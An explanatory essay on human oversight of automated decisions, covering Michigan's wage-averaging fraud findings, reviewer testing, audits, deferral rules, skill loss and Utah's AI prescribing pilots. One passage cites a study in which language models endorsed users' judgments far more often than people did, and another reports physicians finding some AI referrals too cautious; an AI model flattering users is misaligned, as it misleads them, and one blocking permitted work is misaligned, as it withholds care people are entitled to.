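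The error rate that people usually quote, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016 (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The state then reviewed every fraud finding that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator (the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)).

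In most of the reversed fraud findings, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. Finding them guilty of fraud was still a serious error, because fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two wage records can't show intent.

The state didn't choose at random which cases investigators saw, so we can't conclude that they halved the error rate. They may have done more good than these figures suggest, because the figures cover only people who received a penalty and leave out anyone the investigators cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 cases sent to investigators were wrong, the same share as among the computer's own findings, and the investigators kept all 15 correct ones. For 44% of the remaining cases to be wrong, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 wrong ones and miss 12.

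Even so, nearly 10,000 wrong findings got past them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, gives an interim count of the reasons for reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for seven weeks would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those on benefits. An investigator who started from that average would reach the same false conclusion, however carefully she worked.

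Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a 2017 court settlement made the change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). People who had lost money waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

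### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an overseer to reduce risk. She must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions (which includes staying alert), and want to do her job. The Robodebt staff had the power to stop a notice but little reason to use it. Michigan's investigators could clear people but often lacked the weekly wage figures they needed to know whom to clear.

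The reviewer's information probably matters most, because a second look at the same data will repeat any mistake in it. The Allegheny workers had another source of information, and so did Michigan's later reviewers when they reached the claimant. Cases in which they did so accounted for 15% of the reversals in the interim count, or about 1,000 cases.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on what she has to find out. The child-protection teams had only minutes for each family, but they divided the work, with one member looking up records while another took notes. An office can test whether its reviewers have enough time by giving them unlimited time on a random sample of files and counting how many decisions change.

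A reviewer's authority is of little use if only one answer is safe to give. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation but not to accept one. They still rejected about a third of these investigations, though workers with more to fear might not have. Green lists supervisors' approval and written reasons for overrides as practices to test. An office that asks for reasons for overrides could also ask for them in a random sample of agreements, so that agreeing isn't always less work.

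### Testing the reviewer

Airports already test people whose job is to notice rare problems. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted the threats. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this technique as a way to keep overseers alert.

A benefits office could do the same by mixing 50 invented files with known errors into a reviewer's work. If she catches the errors in 20 of them, her detection rate is 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. If she also finds 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 30 in total, and she missed about 18. Reviewing the invented files takes a little over eight hours at ten minutes each. Real errors may be harder to spot than invented ones, in which case she probably missed more than 18.

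Counting overrides is easier but much less informative. In this invented example, three offices each handle 1,000 cases and override the AI in 3% of them.

| Office | AI's errors | Overrides that fix an error | Overrides that create one | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 29 | 58 |

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time. This rate doesn't show whether their review helped, because it could occur with a good AI and an excellent reviewer, with a poor AI, or where decisions would be better without the reviewer.

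Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Such a rule would count against office A, and any office could satisfy it with a few pointless overrides.

The recorded override rate may not be the true one. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people involved in pretrial risk assessment, most of them in Virginia. Officers there must give the court written reasons when they formally override a recommendation. But officers also described changing the inputs, which leaves no such record. One disagreed with the official test of whether a defendant counts as employed, and thought the test should be whether the person had a job that filled 20 hours a week. An officer who scores the form that way may change the recommendation without formally overriding it.

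To learn whether overrides improve results, an office has to determine the right answer for random samples of both overrides and cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. If it checks only the overrides, it will miss the errors its reviewers accepted. A benefits office can check cases by getting payslips and calling the family, but checking bail decisions is harder because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

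### Approving the system first

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency to justify the whole system before using it. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only where rigorous research shows that it helps.

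Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to rely on human oversight must also test it, first in quick, cheap experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the overseeing. The agency then submits its report to the public or an elected body for approval. Green models this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

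This process could catch a flaw that affects everyone, such as Michigan's averaging of wages. It won't catch a wrong entry in one person's file or a fault that appears later, like Allegheny's. It also takes time, and delaying a good tool harms the people it would have helped, as may have happened to the children in the trial's control group. Green wants proof that human oversight works before anyone depends on it. His own proposal probably wouldn't meet that standard, because Cambridge having a rule isn't evidence that the rule has prevented any harm.

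### Audits

Even a small audit can catch faults that appear after approval. If Michigan had thoroughly investigated 50 randomly chosen computer findings in the first month, it could have expected to reverse more than 40 of them. Rarer faults are harder to find. If an error affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including no affected cases.

The EDPS points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and that people outside the sample get no help unless the agency acts on what it learns. Michigan's full review led to repayments, but it ended two years after the computer stopped making findings. The EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine the software and the staff, including how much staff rely on it and whether they have time to disagree. It describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate auditors and other overseers so that they don't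 become too close to the organisation they check.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds audits into a framework with at least three layers. One person checks individual outputs as they appear, others watch for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce the law. Gaube and colleagues would judge the framework by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe, which is a better measure than whether a human was present. The framework is still a plan, though, and the paper lists many open questions about how to carry it out.

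### Appeals

An appeal can bring in facts that no database contains. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges in Michigan reversed or changed 41% of the unemployment agency decisions they reviewed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency notes that hearings often produce facts it hadn't seen.

But few people appeal. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%. The state later reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, and many of them don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. An agency could take on some of that burden by automatically sending a share of adverse decisions to a second official.

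That official should probably not see the score. The EDPS describes a version of the "four-eyes principle" in which two people judge a case separately, so that one can't sway the other. Likewise, an official who never sees the score can't give it too much weight or count its evidence twice. Having two officials judge each case roughly doubles the staff time, and it won't help if both work from the same bad data. The Michigan figures don't distinguish appeals by what the judge had seen, so they can't show how much difference hiding the score would make.

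### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the link between one person and a machine. She means the relationships among the professionals who use a system, and their relationships with its developers and with the people they make decisions about. A confident answer from an AI may discourage a professional from asking a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, so a professional who consults a model instead of a colleague may hear less criticism.

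Her essay doesn't test its theory, but the child-protection trial gives it some support. Workers in that trial discussed every family as a group, and the tool reduced disparities more in larger teams. Managers didn't assign people to teams at random, so something else about the larger teams could explain the difference.

Affected people can correct errors that professionals don't know to look for. A claimant, for example, knows which weeks she worked. Contacting her takes a phone call or a letter, and the 1,000 or so reversals that followed such contact in Michigan are decent evidence that it is worth the effort. The EDPS would also involve affected groups when an organisation designs a system. In Michigan, they might have questioned the averaging of wages over a quarter. There is less evidence for this kind of involvement, and the people with time to attend meetings may not be the ones most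 at risk.

### Reasons to keep a reviewer who catches little

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, American law professors, agree with much of Green's criticism but defend a place for people in automated decisions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they point out that a person might do other jobs besides correcting errors. She might slow the process down, take over when the system breaks, give reasons for the result, or treat the person affected with respect. They warn that a badly designed combination can have the worst faults of both, with a slow and biased human slowing down a rigid machine. Their main advice to lawmakers is to specify the person's job and give her what it requires.

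This limits what Green's evidence can prove, since studies of accuracy don't show whether a welfare applicant benefits from having someone to talk to. But it also makes it harder to excuse an agency that promises one thing and provides another. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for the habit of calling a system safe because it has a "human in the loop", without showing that the human has any effect. An office may have good reason to employ an official who explains decisions kindly and almost never changes them, as long as it doesn't tell families that she is there to catch mistakes.

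## How could decisions be divided between people and AI?

An agency can use deferral, a rule that sends some cases to the AI to decide and others to a person. A doctor who follows an AI except for patients with unusual anatomy is using a simple version of deferral. Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their radiology experiment that dividing cases this way would usually work better than showing radiologists the AI's predictions.

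### The rule

The expected loss from a decision is the chance of a mistake multiplied by how bad the mistake would be. Each case should go to whichever decider has the lower expected loss, counting the cost of the person's time:

send the case to a person if L_AI > L_person + c

L_AI and L_person are the expected losses if the AI or the person decides the case, and c is the cost of the person's time. If a mistake costs $1,000, and the AI has a 35% chance of making one and the person a 20% chance, having the person decide reduces the expected loss by $150. She should decide the case if her time costs less than that.

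Deciding whether to pass a case from an AI to a person requires knowing whether the person is likely to do better, as well as how confident the AI is. If a scan is too blurred for any radiologist to read, sending it to one because the AI's confidence is low would only waste the radiologist's time.

In an invented example, an office has 700 easy cases and 300 hard ones. The AI is right on 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones, while people are right on 90% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. The table shows the number of correct decisions.

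| Who decides | 700 easy cases | 300 hard cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 665 | 195 | 860 |
| People | 630 | 240 | 870 |
| The AI on easy cases, people on hard ones | 665 | 240 | 905 |

Dividing the cases leads to 35 fewer mistakes than leaving them all to people, and people handle only 300 cases. If they had time for only 100 of the hard ones, the office would still get 875 right. But the office has to be able to tell which cases are hard. If it sends a tenth of the easy cases to people and a tenth of the hard ones to the AI, the total falls from 905 to 897. If it assigns cases by tossing a coin, the total is 865, which is worse than leaving everything to people.

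The division also changes the legal position of the people in the 700 easy cases, because the decisions about them would count as solely automated under European and British law. The AI gets 35 of these cases wrong, and the office won't find out about an error unless someone appeals or an auditor happens to pick the case.

### Learning which cases to send

Computer scientists call the problem of finding such a rule from data "learning to defer". David Madras and colleagues worked on it in 2018, but the usual starting point is a training method from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). The method needs past cases with both the correct answer and a person's answer.

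The trick is to give the AI one extra option. If a scan is either clear or suspicious, the AI divides 100% between "clear", "suspicious" and "defer". Training then minimises this loss, averaged over the past cases:

loss = −log p(correct answer) − R × log p(defer)

R is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 if not, so the AI does better by putting weight on the correct answer and on "defer" in the kinds of cases that people tend to get right. With enough data, the weights become proportional to each answer's chance of being correct and, for "defer", the person's chance of being right. In a hard case from the example, the two answers have a 65% and a 35% chance of being correct, and the person has an 80% chance of being right. The answers therefore get weights of 36% and 19%, and "defer" gets 44%, the most weight, so the case goes to a person. In an easy case, the AI's best answer gets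 50% and "defer" gets 47%, so the AI decides it.

This guarantee holds only if the past cases come with correct answers. Bail records don't, because of the selective labels problem.

More recent methods also account for the person's time. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), on numerical predictions, the system consults an expert only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds a penalty for using the expert's time. The paper also notes that while such a system is in use, it may be possible to check how its own prediction would have done in every case, but usually not how an expert it didn't consult would have done. An office that sends every easy case to the AI will therefore never learn whether its staff have become better or worse at those cases.

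The paper describes a system that consults an expert but learns to correct the expert's answers. This could be sensible for a sales forecast, but in a court it would let the software make the final decision even in cases it had referred to a judge.

### Loss of skill

The example assumes that people stay as good at the hard cases as they were when they decided everything. If h is their accuracy on those cases after the AI takes the easy ones, the office gets 665 + 300h cases right. That is more than the original 870 only if h is above 205/300, or about 68%. A fall of 12 percentage points would eliminate the gain, and if people's accuracy fell below 65%, the office would get more cases right by giving them all to the AI.

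People's skills could plausibly decline if AI handles the routine cases. The pilots of Air France 447 had to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised in. A radiologist who never reads an ordinary scan may also lose her sense of what one looks like, and a trainee may never develop it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced this AI. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

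The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (its confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), but nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with nearly 1,400 colonoscopies in total, so the doctors may have been rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

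They also had an AI's help, so the study doesn't show what happens to people who get only the hard cases. If accuracy on the hard cases in the example fell by the same proportion, from 80% to about 63%, the office would get 854 right, fewer than the AI alone. Finding adenomas isn't the same as being accurate, so this only roughly indicates how much a loss of that size would matter.

An office could guard against this by sending some easy cases to people at random. Sending 5% of them, or 35 cases, would add fewer than two mistakes on average. So few cases probably wouldn't keep anyone in practice, but over a few years they would show whether people were getting worse. Researchers have begun to study how to adjust a deferral rule when its experts change, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026).

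### One reader or two

An AI can also decide how much human attention a case gets without deciding the case. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also helped the radiologists as they read. If about one mammogram in ten scores a 10, 1,000 mammograms need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction that is close to the 44% in the trial.

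Among the first 80,033 women in the trial, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference was just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rates in the full trial were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms.

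Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some would never have caused any trouble. For the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could easily be chance, but the trial did show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, which was its aim.

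Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, and very little from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, 80.5% overstates the benefit of AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should help to settle this, because radiologists should find fewer cancers then if the AI caught them early.

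For dividing work between radiologists and AI, the 44% reduction in radiologists' reading, with no detectable harm, is at least as important as the extra cancers found. But no woman got her result from the AI alone. The trial also can't separate the effect of using the AI's score to assign readers from the effect of the AI's help during reading.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It takes more human time than MASAI's approach, but the AI can't sway the first two readers.

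### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further, at least formally, by letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for $4 each. The service began in January 2026 under a programme that lets the state suspend certain rules so companies can test new technology. Utah is doing this partly because it is short of doctors. An executive at Intermountain Health, a hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

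The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how an AI can renew prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the AI checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the drug is working, whether she has had the blood tests it requires, and about side effects, allergies and other medicines. If it finds no problems, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it must pass her to a physician, and she can ask for one at any time.

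The agreement lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. The AI can't start a drug or change a dose. The state later removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*).

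Physicians are supposed to reduce their review in three stages. They check the first 250 patients' renewals before anything reaches a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then a sample of 5% to 10% each month. The state has since tightened the first stage by requiring 250 renewals for each group of drugs. Doctronic still needs permission to move to the next stage. The company seems to have planned a lighter second stage, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it will sample only 10% of cases in that stage.

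In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live, and it argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state refused the next day, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

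The board is describing how a refill ought to work, but Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks eight sets of questions could be more thorough than that, though less thorough than a visit. Without the AI, some patients would run out of their medicine, while others would see a doctor who noticed that something had changed.

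In October 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot's first term was due to end that month, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still open to patients in mid-November. It also relays figures from the radio station KUER, which reported that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. At most two groups of drugs could therefore have reached 250 renewals. After nine months, the best-known example of an AI that prescribes by itself had mostly drafted decisions for a doctor to approve.

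### What agreement with doctors can show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered it too cautious in about a third of them. (The 72% doesn't match the later count of fewer than 600 renewals from 2,317 requests. Many requests may have failed the identity or prescription checks before the AI could recommend anything.)

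Doctronic prefers to quote a figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI, and the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not approved the renewal. Reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second physician might have objected to some of the 91% of renewals that the first approved.

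State officials told the medical board that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. But if doctors often disagree with each other, agreement with a doctor is a poor measure of whether the AI is right. The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered. Jaiswal and colleagues, whose 2026 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* Nonalgorithmic summarises, found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it can't, it has to take a patient's word that she had her blood test, and the physician checking its work may have to do the same. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered requiring access to patients' existing records for the pilot, and officials later listed stronger requirements on records among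 their planned improvements.

Small samples can also miss rare harms. A dangerous error that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 22% chance of turning up among 250 renewals and a 71% chance among 1,250. Even if the physicians reviewing the first stage found nothing seriously wrong, the true rate of serious errors could be above 1%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, says the state had received no reports of serious incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either. By September, both physicians had disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns.

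It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. The state promises that a licensed physician's name will be on every prescription, so that a practitioner is accountable for it. But the name seems to do little more than make the prescription valid, because under the agreement the licensing division won't discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the AI, provided she has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself.

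### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, another company, Nolla Health, began offering Utah patients new prescriptions rather than renewals, without a doctor writing them. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs of her face and chooses among eight creams and gels (HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)). It turns away or refers children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. Choosing a first treatment is harder than renewing one, but a mistake with acne treatment usually causes dry or peeling skin, while a mistake with a blood thinner can kill. By the expected-loss rule, acne could be the better place to start letting AI prescribe.

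Doctors will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that, to move to the next stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient it should have referred. One hundred patients is a small enough sample that an app with a true agreement rate of only 92% would have a fair chance of passing.

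### When should an AI act alone?

In a 2026 *JAMA* article, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues expect that in some tasks, AI alone will outperform physicians who use it. If so, requiring a physician's approval would make care worse in those tasks. The diagnostic trials are consistent with this, since doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone, but they tested only written cases.

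The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that assists a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said of the acne pilot that AI tools can help but shouldn't practise medicine on their own. If they do, he would hold them to the very high standards that apply to humans, and HealthDay quotes him as doubting that they can "meet that burden". The association has an interest in the answer, since its members are the people AI would replace. But Whyte's doubt and Emanuel and colleagues' view are both predictions, and a good trial could prove Whyte wrong about acne without proving him wrong about heart failure.

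In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that, except in special circumstances, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than people in the relevant domain or part of a domain. They reason that people stay alert when using a poor system but stop checking one that is usually right. Since users will then miss its remaining errors, the system should make fewer errors than people would.

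Because the rule applies to parts of a domain, it works well with deferral. In the example, the AI could qualify for the easy cases, where its accuracy is 95% against a person's 90%, but not for the hard ones. The rule is stricter than the expected-loss rule, which would give a case to an AI that was only as good as a person but cheaper. Zerilli and colleagues' concern about inattention doesn't fully justify the difference, because a test of the AI by itself already counts the errors that nobody catches. A better reason for the extra margin is that the AI's accuracy could fall after the test without anyone noticing.

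By this standard, Utah is collecting the wrong evidence. An AI that was better than physicians would sometimes disagree with them, and a target of 95% agreement would penalise it for that. To find out whether Doctronic's AI is better, the state would have to randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal, then compare missed doses, overdue blood tests and hospital admissions. Sweden ran a similar trial for breast screening, though the AI had much less authority there.

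### Who should draw the line?

The expected-loss rule needs figures for how bad each mistake is and how much a person's time is worth. Neither is a technical matter, so the company that sells the AI shouldn't set them alone. After physicians found many of the AI's referrals too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change may well be right, but it would alter which cases the AI decides and which go to doctors, just as a new stage of the pilot would, and the state should have to approve it in the same way.

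In Utah, companies propose the safety targets and state officials approve them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the refill programme was a doctor, although the state says medical professionals reviewed the programme before launch. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the medical board to press for stronger safeguards. The state has since set up a working group with the board and will have outside evaluators vet new proposals. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. Patients have no comparable role, although they bear the risk and would gain most from cheaper renewals.

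Whoever gives an AI the authority to make decisions must also be able to withdraw it. A severe reaction to one of Nolla's prescriptions would pause the AI's authority and return every case to physicians. A slow decline in accuracy is harder to act on, because no single event triggers the change. The state would have to decide in advance what error rate would end the AI's authority over a group of drugs, and keep enough physicians in practice to take the cases back.

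One long-term model that Utah officials have put to the medical board is a "digital residency", in which an AI would earn independence under supervision, as a young doctor does. But Doctronic's proposal provides for regular updates and for using clinical results to train the AI further, so, unlike a young doctor, the AI that reaches the third stage may not be the same one that physicians checked in the first. After a large enough change, the count of 250 should start again.
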